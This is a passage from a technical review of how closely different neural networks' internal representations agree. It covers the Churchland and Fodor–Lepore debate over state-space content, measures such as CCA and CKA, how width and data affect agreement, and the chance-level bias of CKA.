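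Networks can also agree more closely on the distances between category means than on those between individual pictures. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories such as cats and trucks. They correlated the distances between 1,000 test pictures across networks and squared the correlations. In the final layer, the squared correlation of Euclidean distances was 0.95 for category means and 0.74 for individual pictures. With correlation distance (one minus the correlation between two activation vectors), the figures were 0.88 and 0.44.

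Mehrer and colleagues found evidence against the idea that training a network to separate categories leaves their positions relative to one another free to vary, although this seems to have happened in the narrow face networks. Averaging did not explain their result, because when they assigned pictures to ten groups at random, the group means agreed significantly less well between networks than the category means did. A network could learn how the CIFAR-10 categories are related from the pictures, since a cat looks more like a dog than like a truck. Faces of different people in similar poses provide much less information of this kind.

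*Exploring the Manifold of Neural Networks Using Diffusion Geometry* (2024) also reports nearly identical distances between ten category means in networks with more than 93% accuracy. That finding is harder to interpret, because networks that spaced their categories almost evenly would produce the same result, even if the small differences in spacing were unrelated across networks.

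## The dispute over whether matching distances mean matching content

Townsend's colour networks placed the same hues next to each other even when they had different numbers of hidden units. To say that these networks share a concept of yellow would be a claim about content, the philosophers' word for what an internal state is about and what it conveys about that thing. Paul Churchland thought that matching positions could support such a claim, but Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore thought that they could not.

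### Position as content

In Churchland's early account, each axis of an activation space has its own meaning. Townsend reproduces Churchland's example of a colour space with one axis for each band of wavelengths, in which a colour is a position along the axes. In a space for faces, one axis might stand for the width of the nose. A state's coordinates then give its content, and two states are similar in content if they lie close together.

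People who use the same word have different beliefs about the thing it names, and philosophers have no agreed way to tell which of these beliefs are part of the word's meaning. This makes it hard to say when two people mean exactly the same thing. The account seemed to offer a way around this old difficulty because it treats meanings as positions, so it might be enough for two people's meanings to be close rather than identical.

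Fodor and Lepore objected in their 1992 book *Holism* that closeness makes sense only within a single space. Your concept can lie near mine only if our spaces have the same axes, and the axes are the same only if they mean the same thing. The account of similar meaning therefore depends on the axes having identical meanings.

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, break this objection into separate questions. They ask what determines the choice of axes, since an apple has a place in a space of colours but red could equally have a place in a space of fruits. They also ask where the axes get their meaning. If the redness axis gets its meaning from a causal link with red things, the concept DOG could get its meaning from a causal link with dogs, and the space would be unnecessary. Finally, they ask how to compare people whose axes differ. Suppose you think Nebraska is about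 a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and I have never heard of Guadalajara. Your concept NEBRASKA has a position on an axis that I lack, and nothing in the geometry determines how much this matters.

### Churchland's solid and its formula

In 1998 Churchland largely gave up the idea that the axes of the space have meaning. According to a passage that Shea quotes, a point's content depends on its position relative to the other contentful points in the space and on its causal relations to features of the environment, and no longer on its position relative to the axes.

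Churchland pictured the relative positions as a solid. Take the category means of a network, join every pair with a straight line, and the lines are the edges of a solid with one corner per category. His illustration used two imaginary networks that sort faces into four families, the Hatfields, Andersons, Wilsons and McCoys. Their solids have different locations and orientations but the same shape. To measure how closely two solids match, he proposed

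similarity = 1 − average[ |AB − A′B′| / (AB + A′B′) ]

where AB is the length of an edge in one network, A′B′ is the length of the corresponding edge in the other, and the average runs over all edges. To remove the effect of overall size, he suggested multiplying every A′B′ by a constant c, the total edge length in the first network divided by the total in the second.

Applied to the three-stimulus networks from the start of this report, the formula gives 0.67 for X and Y before rescaling and 1 after, because Y's triangle is X's at twice the size. For X and Z, whose distances are 3, 4, 5 and 5, 4, 3, it gives 0.83, although their correlation of distances is −1. Distances of 13, 14 and 15 correlate perfectly with X's, but the formula gives 0.94 after rescaling because it reflects a difference in the triangles' shapes that the correlation misses.

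Churchland gave no results for his formula and relied instead on those of Laakso and Cottrell. He thought that their method, which compares all the points, was a finer-grained version of comparing category means. Townsend's narrow face networks are a counterexample, because they agreed well over all pictures but hardly at all on category means. In an appendix, Townsend also tried Churchland's formula on his networks with 5 to 25 hidden units. In each cell of the table below, the first figure is for the smaller colour set or the CAFE faces, and the second is for the larger colour set or the Yale faces.

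| Points compared | Churchland's formula | Correlation of distances |
|---|---|---|
| Hue networks, all samples | 0.91, 0.92 | 0.90, 0.94 |
| Hue networks, category means | 0.97, 0.96 | 0.92, 0.97 |
| Face networks, all pictures | 0.89, 0.90 | 0.83, 0.74 |
| Face networks, category means | 0.94, 0.93 | 0.07, 0.07 |
| Face networks, within a category | 0.51, 0.53 | 0.08, 0.23 |

The formula gives the hue networks and the face networks almost the same score for their category means, although only the hue networks' means share an arrangement.

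Unrelated networks can score high when the distances within each are nearly equal. Suppose the distances in each network are roughly normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of s, and are unrelated between the networks. Two corresponding distances then differ by about 1.13s on average. Dividing this difference by their sum, which is about 2, and subtracting the result from 1 gives an expected score of about 1 − 0.56s. If s is 0.1, two unrelated arrangements score about 0.94, the figure Townsend found for the CAFE networks.

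The scores within categories support this reading. For CAFE, the correlation is as low within a category as between category means, but the formula's score drops from 0.94 between means to 0.51 within a category. Distances between pictures of one person probably vary much more than distances between people, so unrelated lists of distances differ by larger fractions. The formula's score therefore depends heavily on how uneven the distances are, whether or not the same distances are long in both networks.

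Townsend concludes that the correlation is the better measure, which seems right for judging whether two networks arrange their categories alike. One could partly repair the formula by shuffling the people in one network and checking whether the true pairing scores higher than the shuffled ones. For the narrow face networks, the true pairing presumably would not score much higher.

### Neural axes and semantic axes

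In their 1999 reply to Churchland, Fodor and Lepore distinguish a neural axis, which gives the activation of one neuron, from a semantic axis, which gives the degree to which something has a property, such as being red. Their challenge had concerned people with different semantic axes, but Churchland claimed only that the new measures could reveal similarities despite differences in wiring, sensory input and the number of neurons. They think he instead answered the question of how two creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states. They compare it to asking how a vacuum tube and a transistor can both be amplifiers.

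They then argue that solving the neural problem would not automatically solve the semantic one. Even a philosopher who holds that every mental state is a physical state need only accept that identical brain states have identical contents. This does not imply that two states share content when they merely correspond under some mapping between brains of different sizes. Churchland would need a further argument that the mapping preserves content, and they find none in his work.

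Shea replies that the objection depends on each hidden unit having its own meaning, so that adding a unit adds a semantic axis. Churchland had abandoned that idea, though not very clearly. This reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because Fodor and Lepore insist that neurons and meanings are different things. They can accept that units have no individual meanings and still ask why similar distances between activation vectors should amount to similar content.

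Laakso and Cottrell's sequential networks show that matching distances do not guarantee matching content. In the first experiment, their hidden layers came to resemble those of networks that received light readings, although their own input was only a serial number in colour order (1 to 115 for red). Randomly renumbering the samples would make a sequential network start giving wrong names but would not affect the other networks. A state in the sequential network could be taken to mean "red" or "numbered between 1 and 115", and the distances alone do not determine which.

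### The embedding argument

Fodor and Lepore next argue that adding axes can change a concept. Suppose that I have only three semantic axes (hard to soft, black to white and heavy to light) and that they fix my concept ROCK. You share these axes and place rocks at the same positions on them, but you also have an animacy axis and believe that rocks are more animate than turtles. You may even have an abstractness axis and think that rocks are about as abstract as numbers. My space fits inside yours, but our concepts of a rock are hardly similar.

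Fodor and Lepore aim this argument at Churchland's remark that if two spaces of different dimensionality contain solids of the same shape, each solid lies within a flat subspace of the same dimensionality, so the two can be compared. They take him to mean that one person's axes are a subset of another's, but his remark seems to require much less. Any three points lie in a plane, however many axes the space has, and that plane can be tilted at any angle to the axes, so no unit of one network needs a counterpart in the other.

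The correlation of distances uses the distances in each full space, including whatever the extra axes contribute, and doesn't embed one space in another. The ROCK example therefore does not show that the two concepts would count as similar under this measure, as a calculation with invented numbers makes clear.

Suppose that in my space ROCK is 3 from ANVIL and 4 from TURTLE, and ANVIL is 5 from TURTLE. Your space places all three at the same positions on the same axes, but it also has an axis for animacy.

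| Your animacy values (rock, anvil, turtle) | Your three distances | Correlation with mine |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 9 | 3, 9.8, 10.3 | 0.89 |
| 12, 0, 9 | 12.4, 5, 10.3 | −0.27 |
| 1, 0, 0.75 | 3.2, 4.0, 5.1 | above 0.99 |

In the first row, you have ordinary beliefs about animacy, and the correlation stays high. In the second row, you think rocks are more animate than turtles, and the correlation falls below zero, as Fodor and Lepore would want. But the correlation is a single score for all three concepts, so it doesn't measure ROCK separately.

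The third row is more helpful to their case. It represents the same strange beliefs as the second, but with every animacy value divided by 12, and the disagreement almost disappears from the score. So the result depends on the weight of the animacy axis. Fodor and Lepore had raised this problem too. Two people may agree that literacy is relevant to both philosophers and engineers but disagree about which group needs it more, and it is unclear how different this makes their concepts.

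In an artificial network, training sets the scale of the activations, so the distances between them always reflect some weighting. Churchland can therefore reply that comparison across spaces of different dimensionality is well defined. He still needs a reason to think that the weighting produced by training is the one that matters for meaning.

### The same state in a larger brain

In the last step of their reply, Fodor and Lepore conclude that even brain states, if defined by their function, do not keep their identity when a small space is embedded in a larger one. For example, a certain pattern of activity in a small brain might cause the animal to flee. If more neurons are added, and the original ones stay connected to one another as before, the old pattern may no longer cause flight, or do anything at all, because its effects now depend on the new connections.

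This argument is a stronger objection to the correlation of distances than the one about subspaces, because the distances in a hidden layer do not depend on its outgoing connections. For example, swapping the outgoing connections to the "red" and "green" output units of a trained colour network would leave the hidden layer's distances unchanged. Their correlation with the original distances would therefore be 1, but the states that used to produce "red" would now produce "green".

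Laakso and Cottrell avoided this problem by comparing networks trained to give the same names to the same samples. According to Shea, they restrict their test to such cases. The restriction is sensible, but it means researchers match the networks' functions before they measure any distances. A high score then adds information about how the networks arrange the samples, but researchers would be wrong to infer the shared function from it.

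### What the shared stimuli supply

The measure also relies on external information, because Laakso and Cottrell use the shared samples to match each point in one network with a point in the other.

Churchland thought that a common reference point might be unnecessary, because there would generally be only one way to match two solids of the same shape. This is true of an irregular solid, but matching by shape can give the wrong pairing. X and Z have triangles of the same shape and size. The best fit places X's corner for stimulus A on Z's corner for stimulus C. If content were only a matter of position among other states, X's response to A would have the same content as Z's response to C. And if the categories are almost equally spaced, as they may be in the narrow face networks, many pairings fit about equally well. (Later work on image and text models tries to recover pairings from distances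 alone.)

Churchland's definition avoids the wrong match through its second condition, that content also depends on causal relations to the environment. A and C respond to different things, so their contents differ. But this raises the earlier question about dogs. If causal links determine which state stands for which thing, it is not obvious what the distances add to content. They might show which things the network treats as alike or different, which the causal links alone do not show.

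Perceptual states are easy to pair, since two people can look at the same colour sample. A concept such as NEBRASKA is much harder to pair. We could show both people the word, but treating their responses as a pair assumes that the word expresses a corresponding concept in each person, which is part of the dispute.

### Whether similar content would be enough

Fodor and Lepore also doubt that similarity of content would be useful even if someone could measure it. Many explanations of behaviour depend on a desire and a belief having the same content. We can explain a woman's trip to a shop if she wants a diamond and believes that the shop sells diamonds. The explanation fails if her belief is only about something similar, such as a convincing imitation. Likewise, being in a coma on one's deathbed is quite like being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is in a coma.

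These examples illustrate the principle that things are always similar in some respect, and that it can matter which. Townsend's narrow face networks, for example, all group pictures by person but arrange the people differently from one another, so anyone who calls their contents similar has to say in what respect.

Shea agrees that similarity of content makes no sense unless contents could in principle be identical. He thinks the measure allows for this, with a correlation of 1 as the limiting case. However, a correlation of 1 is weaker than identity, since the side lengths of two differently shaped triangles can correlate perfectly. A stricter condition would require the distances to match after rescaling.

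### Clusters, arrangements and use

Shea's own theory gives the distances a smaller role. He holds that clusters of points carry the content in a hidden layer, and that each cluster represents the task-relevant property that its samples share and that distinguishes them from samples in other clusters. His evidence is that networks often handle new inputs correctly when those inputs fall into existing clusters. NETtalk, a network trained to turn written letters into speech sounds, grouped vowels apart from consonants in its hidden layer, although its output units stood for individual sounds.

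In Shea's theory, distances identify the clusters, but the distances between clusters are not part of their content. Churchland and Shea should therefore disagree about the narrow face networks. These networks all group the pictures by person, so for Shea their states can have the same contents. For Churchland, the contents should be largely different, because his solids depend on how the category means are arranged. The overall correlation of 0.83 is a misleading measure of how similar those solids are, but it does reflect the grouping that matters in Shea's theory.

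Shea therefore calls a high score on Laakso and Cottrell's test a sufficient but unnecessarily strict condition for similar content. Even its sufficiency depends on the networks having clusters and on his account of what those clusters represent. His account would probably assign "red" to the sequential network's first cluster, because its samples share redness, which is relevant to the task. That seems generous, since the network would fail if the samples were renumbered.

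The philosopher Francisco Calvo Garzón raised the opposite objection in 2003. People can share a concept while differing in their other beliefs about the thing, which philosophers call collateral information, as in the Nebraska example. According to Shea, Calvo Garzón argued that the test fails when two networks have the same contents but arrange them differently, and that networks trained on different samples, or in a different order, would almost certainly arrange them differently.

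The second part of this objection is an empirical prediction that different training leads to different arrangements, and the colour results count against it. Townsend trained his networks on random selections of three quarters of the samples, and the category means of his hue networks still agreed closely. The means of the narrow face networks did not, as Calvo Garzón would have predicted. So whether the prediction holds depends on the material.

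O'Brien and Opie hold that hidden states represent a domain by mirroring the relations among the things in it. Townsend argues that his colour networks support them and contradict Shea, because the networks' category means for hue correlated highly with the arrangement of the Munsell colour system. The correlations show a resemblance, but they are weaker evidence that the resemblance gives the states their content, because the average spectra of the hues already had much of the same arrangement before training. The narrow face networks also identified the great majority of withheld pictures without a common arrangement, so successful naming does not require one.

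Others therefore also require the system to use the resemblance. Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, hold that a structure represents something only if its similarity to that thing helps to guide action and the system can detect errors in the structure, for instance by comparing it with information from another source. On their account, a frog that snaps at a dummy and doesn't notice any conflict with the signal from its tongue may not be representing a bug. By the same standard, a trained colour network probably represents nothing, because it has no second source to check its hidden layer against.

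Mamak and Miłkowski also doubt that RSA can identify representations by itself. Each entry in a dissimilarity matrix is a single number, which may show that the responses to a banana and an armadillo are far apart, but not how they differ or how the parts of either object fit together. Mamak and Miłkowski endorse calling such representations "provisional", a term they take from a 2021 paper by the philosopher Adina Roskies.

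Neuroscientists who use RSA accept a version of the requirement. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019), in *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations*, write that calling an activity pattern a representation implies that later neurons use its information in a way that contributes to behaviour. If the noise in the responses is known and the same in every direction, the distances determine how well a later stage could tell any two stimuli apart, but not whether any stage does. To find out, Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen recommend changing the activity and observing the effect on behaviour.

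Such an experiment would be easy to run on a colour-naming network. Its output units only need to separate the colours, so while the network names samples correctly, it makes no difference whether yellow lies next to green or next to purple. The arrangement could still affect its mistakes. If a researcher added random noise to the hidden activations, a network that placed yellow beside green should mistake yellow for green more often than for purple. If it did not confuse nearby colours more often than distant ones, there would be little reason to think the arrangement plays any part in how the network names colours.

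## Wide and narrow versions of the same deep network

Laakso and Cottrell's colour-naming networks arranged the colours in much the same way whether they had 3 hidden units or 10. Those networks had one hidden layer each, while networks that recognise objects in photographs often have dozens. Most of these are convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over the picture, and each filter produces one channel, a map of how strongly it responds at each position. A layer's width is its number of channels. Researchers can easily train wide and narrow versions of one network by multiplying every layer's width by the same factor and keeping the rest of the design unchanged.

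The first comparisons used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which ignores how much the activations vary along each direction. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) dealt with this by running CCA on only the leading principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, keeping enough of them to account for a fixed share of the total variance (usually 99%).

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, measured similarity by giving more weight to the correlations that account for more of the layer's activity. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 at each of thirteen widths, from a quarter to seven times the width of a standard design. They compared networks of the same width with one another and found that the wider ones were much more alike.

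They also controlled for layer size by comparing 128 randomly chosen filters from the final layer at every width, which is the whole layer in the narrowest networks and less than 4% of it in the widest. They expected this sampling to make the wide networks look less alike, if anything.

The wider networks were also more accurate. The correlation between test accuracy and the CCA distance between networks was −0.96, so it is hard to tell whether the networks were similar because they were wide or because they had learned the task well. In another experiment, Morcos and colleagues trained networks on the same set of randomly scrambled labels. These networks memorised their training pictures almost perfectly, but their later hidden layers were no more similar to one another than to those of networks trained on the true labels. Training on the same labels was therefore not enough to make the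 later layers similar.

### Why CCA cannot compare very wide layers

Kornblith and colleagues' theorem against measures like CCA, which are invariant to every invertible linear map, has a short proof. Suppose there are n stimuli and two layers with p units each, where p is at least n. Let X and Y be the tables of the layers' activations, with one row per stimulus, and assume that both have full rank, so no row is a weighted sum of the others in its table.

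1. The n rows of X are independent vectors in a space of p dimensions. Add p − n further rows so that together they span the whole space, and call the resulting square table X′. Do the same for Y to get Y′.
2. Both square tables have inverses, so the table A = X′⁻¹Y′ exists and has an inverse too.
3. By construction, X′A = Y′. The first n rows of this equation say that XA = Y.
4. The measure ignores invertible linear maps. For any third layer Z, the score of X with Z therefore equals the score of XA with Z, which is the score of Y with Z.

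The proof does not depend on what either network has learned. Even if Y were a table of random numbers, it would get the same score with Z as a trained network would. If X and Z are the same layer, that score equals the score for a perfect match.

CCA first subtracts each column's mean, so the rows sum to zero and the other rows determine the last one. The same argument therefore works for widths of n − 1 or more.

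Convolutional layers reach this limit easily. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 positions, so a layer with only 16 channels has 16,384 units if each position counts separately, more than the 10,000 images in the test set. Morcos and colleagues avoided the problem by averaging each filter's responses over all positions.

### Finding the matching layer in a retrained network

The theorem rules out some measures for wide layers, but it doesn't show that CKA is any better. To test this, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten networks of identical design from different random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they found the most similar layer in another and counted the match as correct if both layers were in the same position. They compared only the nine layers before the output layer, so guessing would be right about 11% of the time.

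| Measure | Layers matched correctly |
|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| CCA with Morcos and colleagues' weighting | 11.1% |
| Linear regression of one layer on the other | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA without its denominator | 22.2% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel, narrow | 80.6% |
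| CKA with a Gaussian kernel, medium | 99.1% |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel, wide | 99.3% |

(A Gaussian kernel replaces the dot product with a similarity that falls off with distance. The three versions set its reach at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 of the median distance between stimuli.)

Most versions of CCA did no better than guessing. The plain mean did far worse, so it must have consistently picked the wrong layers. One likely reason is that a layer with more units gives CCA more weighted sums to choose from, whatever those units represent.

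CCA did much better on Transformers, the type of network used for most language models. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten Transformers to translate English into German and compared their 12 encoder sublayers, which all have the same width, on 75,804 tokens (words or parts of words). They took activations from four places in each sublayer. Across these places, CCA's mean squared correlation correctly matched 88% to 95% of sublayers and linear CKA matched 74% to 96%, with CCA ahead at three of the four. Large layers of unequal size therefore probably contributed a lot to CCA's failure on the convolutional networks.

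The test also assumes that layers in the same position should be the most similar, which is plausible for networks of identical design. It only checks the ranking of scores, so even if a measure passes perfectly, we may still not know whether a score of 0.8 is high.

### More alike, or closer to a common limit

To study width, Kornblith and colleagues gave every convolutional layer the same number of channels and trained ten networks at each width. As width increased, networks of the same width became more similar to each other and to the widest networks, with linear CKA approaching 1 in both comparisons. Similarity levelled off at fewer channels in the early layers than in the later ones.

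Shared labels don't seem to explain most of this agreement. In another set of networks, Kornblith and colleagues computed CKA separately within each of the ten categories and got results similar to those for all pictures. Early layers were also alike in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has a different set of a hundred categories, and trained networks were much less similar to untrained networks than to each other. The labels probably matter more near the output, because in the last layer before it, two networks shared only about ten dimensions, the same as the number of categories.

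These results could support the claim that wider networks have more similar representations, or the stronger claim that their representations approach a single limit as width grows. Networks close to the same limit must be close to each other, but networks of the same width could have very similar representations even if those representations kept changing as width grew.

Kornblith and colleagues also found that networks were generally more similar to others of their own width than to the widest ones. We would expect the opposite if narrow networks were just noisy copies of wide ones.

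Suppose that each network's table of similarities is the limit's table plus independent noise, and let v be the noise's sum of squares divided by that of the limit's table. Two networks of the same width then have an expected CKA of about 1 / (1 + v), while one of them compared with the noiseless limit has about 1 / √(1 + v). With v = 0.25, these are 0.80 and 0.89, so a narrow network should be more similar to the widest networks than to other narrow ones. Kornblith and colleagues found the reverse, so narrow networks must share something that wide networks lack, or vice versa.

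*Wider Networks Learn Better Features* (2019) reports that the hidden states of wide networks contain interpretable information about the input that seems to be missing from narrow networks with the same test accuracy. A linear classifier trained on a new task also did considerably better with the wide networks' features than with the narrow networks' features.

### Blocks of near-identical layers

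The trend towards greater agreement seems to reverse in very large networks. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) studied ResNets, convolutional networks with extra connections that add a layer's input to its output. They used linear CKA to compare every pair of layers within each network. As the networks became wider or deeper, a long run of consecutive layers with nearly the same representation appeared. Nguyen and colleagues call this the block structure.

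Whether blocks appear depends on the size of the network relative to its training data. When Nguyen and colleagues reduced the training set, blocks appeared in narrower networks too. The layers in a block also contributed little to the network's performance. Linear classifiers trained on each layer were barely more accurate at the end of a block than at the start, and removing some of these layers had little effect on the network's accuracy.

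The blocks differed greatly from one training run to another. In a small ResNet, the layers of two separately trained networks matched about as well as layers within one network. In wide and deep ResNets, the layers outside the block still had some similarity across runs, but the blocks were highly dissimilar. Comparisons between different architectures showed the same pattern.

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the blocks to a small number of pictures with very large activations. In one network these pictures all had blue backgrounds, and in another of the same design they had white ones. The effect depends on the colour itself. Replacing a blue-background picture with a plain square of the same blue made the first network's activations even larger, while a plain white square had much less effect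 on it.

They then left out the 10% of images that dominated most strongly and computed CKA again. The block disappeared in all three networks they examined. In one, leaving out 1% was enough.

CKA is so sensitive to a few images because it weights each pair of principal components by the product of the variances they explain. If one component dominates in each layer, the score is close to the squared cosine of the angle between those two components.

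For example, suppose that 1% of the pictures produce a component with 80% of a layer's variance, and the remaining 20% is spread evenly over 20 other directions. Two networks that have different dominant pictures but arrange everything else identically have a CKA of only about 0.003. The CKA rises to about 0.997 if they have the same dominant pictures, even if they arrange everything else in unrelated ways.

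A low CKA between a narrow network and a wide one with a block is therefore weak evidence that they arrange most pictures differently. Recomputing the score without the dominant pictures of either network would give better evidence. The correlation of distances probably has the same weakness, because the distances to a few remote points would be the longest. Nearest-neighbour overlap should be less affected, since each picture contributes equally to the average.

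Wide networks can also be trained without blocks. Nguyen and colleagues reduced the blocks by randomly altering the colours of the training pictures. Penalising any layer whose first component explained more than 20% of the variance eliminated the blocks with no loss of accuracy. This penalty and some other changes to training also made the representations more similar across runs, which suggests that the dominant pictures had caused much of the difference between runs.

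Wide and deep networks still differ slightly in which kinds of images they classify correctly. In the 2020 study, wide ResNets trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, were correct on 74.9% of pictures of structures and geological formations, compared with 74.6% for deep ones. On consumer goods, the deep networks were correct on 72.4% of pictures and the wide ones on 72.1%. Both differences are statistically reliable.

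### Whether features settle down as width grows

The idea of a common limit has a basis in theory, but there is more than one possible limit. Under the usual rules for setting initial weights and learning rates, a network's hidden features change less during training as its width grows, and in the limit they don't change at all. Sufficiently wide networks have almost the same table of similarities, up to scale, even before training, because the dot product between two stimuli sums over many random units. Greater agreement among wider networks could therefore mean that they learned less.

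In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) used the maximal update parameterisation, a set of rules that rescales the initial weights and learning rates so that hidden features keep changing during training however wide the network is. It also keeps the best learning rate nearly the same at every width. This helps make the comparison fair, because Morcos and colleagues had found that 200 networks of the same design fell into five groups corresponding to their learning rates.

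Vyas and colleagues mostly trained their networks with few or no repeated examples. On CIFAR-5m, a set of five million images, networks with a width of 128 already behaved almost like the widest ones throughout training. The width required for this was about 512 on ImageNet and about 4,000 on a language task. The networks had similar training losses and gave similar outputs for individual test items. The CKA between their hidden layers and those of the widest network rose steadily with width. Training changed the distribution of unit values in much the same way at every width, so the networks were not alike merely because they had kept their random features.

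Rising similarity to the widest network doesn't prove that the networks approach a limit as width increases, because networks closer in width to the widest one might resemble it more anyway. Vyas and colleagues also found that the difference between networks of successive widths shrank, but they point out that this doesn't prove it either. For example, the terms of the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without bound.

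They therefore fitted the training loss on ImageNet and the language task with the formula

loss = C·N^(−β) + D

where N is the width and C, β and D are constants. If β is above zero, the loss approaches D as N grows. The fit was excellent, and β was well above zero. This is good evidence that the loss has a limit. The evidence for the hidden layers is less direct, since networks can reach the same loss with different representations.

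Narrow networks also differed systematically from wide ones, as Kornblith and colleagues' results had suggested. Averaging the outputs of many narrow networks reduces the effect of their random starting weights, but a single wide network still did better than the average. At narrow widths, this systematic gap was much larger than the effect of the starting weights. On the harder tasks, narrow networks followed the wide ones early in training and then fell behind, so Vyas and colleagues limit their claim to a fixed training time.

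Agreement across widths was weaker when they trained networks repeatedly on a smaller set of pictures. Performance on the training set then failed to converge even at the largest widths. With half the labels randomised, some averages of narrower networks beat averages of wider ones. Repeated training on limited data may explain why Nguyen and colleagues reached such a different conclusion, since their networks went through the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures 300 times. The two studies also used different rules for scaling the networks, so this may not be the whole explanation.

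### Noise and the number of training examples

Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, studied the effect of data more directly by training pairs of identical networks on separate data sets drawn from the same source. To compare a pair, they took each stimulus's nearest neighbour in one network and found where that neighbour ranked among the stimulus's neighbours in the other. Their score is zero when the ranks are spread evenly and rises as the ranks become more predictable.

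For a simple network with no nonlinear units, they derived a formula for the correlation ρ between what two networks learn, from which their score follows. Let α be the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions, and S the signal-to-noise ratio, the variance of the true weights divided by the variance of the noise in the answers. Then

ρ = S / (S + 1/(α − 1)) when α is above 1

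ρ = αS / (S + 1/(1 − α)) when α is below 1

| Examples per input dimension (α) | ρ when S = 1 | ρ when S = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Less noise always increases agreement between the networks, but more data can reduce that agreement. At α = 1, a network has just enough freedom to fit its training data exactly, including the noise. The inputs hardly vary along some directions, so fitting the noise along them takes very large weights. The noise differs between networks, so they learn different weights.

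Umar and Laio found a similar dip in networks with nonlinear units, although agreement did not fall to zero. The dip also appeared in convolutional networks trained on separate parts of CIFAR-10, where random labels served as the noise. The two networks in each pair started with the same weights, which may have raised their agreement.

They did not vary width, but their results suggest that wider networks may not always be more alike. In their nonlinear network, the dip came when the number of examples was about equal to the number of weights. With 200 inputs and 20 hidden units, the dip is at about 4,000 examples, and doubling the hidden units would move it to about 8,000. If someone trained both versions on 8,000 examples, the wider networks might well agree less. Morcos and colleagues probably saw no such dip because even their narrowest networks had almost half a million weights for 50,000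 pictures, so every width would be on the same side of the dip.

Umar and Laio also found that more accurate networks are not necessarily more similar. With many examples per weight, networks trained at different noise levels had nearly the same test error but differed in how similar they were to one another. With very few examples, the networks trained on cleaner data were more similar but made larger errors. Morcos and colleagues' correlation of −0.96 between accuracy and distance may therefore hold only when width is what varies.

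## How layer size and sample size change the score

The theorem that rules out CCA for very wide layers does not apply to linear CKA, but linear CKA has a milder form of the same weakness. With few stimuli, two wide layers can score close to 1 even if their activations are unrelated random numbers.

### Two layers of random numbers

Let X be a table of activations with n stimuli as rows and p₁ units as columns, and let Y have the same n rows and p₂ columns. Every entry is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1. Centring the columns hardly matters when n is large, so we omit it.

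Linear CKA compares XXᵀ and YYᵀ, the two tables of dot products between stimuli. A diagonal entry of XXᵀ is the dot product of a stimulus with itself, a sum of p₁ squares, so it is about p₁. Any other entry is a sum of p₁ products of unrelated numbers, so it has mean 0 and variance p₁.

1. The numerator multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the products. The n diagonal products are each about p₁p₂. The rest are as often negative as positive and nearly cancel, which leaves np₁p₂.
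2. The denominator needs the sum of squared entries in each table. In XXᵀ, the diagonal contributes about np₁² and the other entries about n²p₁, so the sum is np₁²(1 + n/p₁). For YYᵀ it is np₂²(1 + n/p₂).
3. Dividing the numerator by the square root of the product of these two sums gives

CKA ≈ 1 / √[(1 + n/p₁)(1 + n/p₂)]

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, cite almost the same formula, with n + 1 in place of n. That version comes from 2008 work by Smilde and colleagues on the RV coefficient, another name for linear CKA.

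| Stimuli | 50 and 50 units | 50 and 1,000 units | 1,000 and 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

With 1,000 stimuli, a 1,000-unit layer scores three times as high against another 1,000-unit layer as against a 50-unit one, even though all these layers contain only noise. Someone who compared one network with a series of wider ones could easily mistake the rising score for convergence.

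All of the inflation in the score comes from the diagonals of the two similarity tables. The diagonal entries compare each stimulus with itself, so they are high whatever the networks do. When the layers are wide and there are few stimuli, these entries outweigh all the others, and both tables resemble the table for a one-hot code, in which each stimulus is similar only to itself.

The correlation of distances uses only distances between different stimuli, so it excludes the diagonal. It also subtracts each network's mean distance. Its average over every possible shuffling of one network's stimuli is exactly zero, because shuffling gives every pair of stimuli the same average distance. For two wide random layers and 100 stimuli, a single correlation usually lies within about 0.1 of zero. Self-similarity therefore does not contribute to the high correlations that Laakso and Cottrell found.

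In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) place RSA in a family of measures whose chance level rises with width, but the chance level of a correlation of distances cannot rise with width. They also show that nearest-neighbour overlap, divided by the number of neighbours k, has a chance level of k/(n − 1) for n stimuli. For ten neighbours and 1,024 stimuli, that is about 0.01 at any width.

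### Leaving out the diagonal

Debiased CKA starts by setting the diagonal of each table to zero. Ordinary centring would then fill the diagonal in again, so the method uses a different formula. For two different stimuli i and j, the adjusted entry is

ãᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ − (rᵢ + rⱼ)/(n − 2) + t/[(n − 1)(n − 2)]

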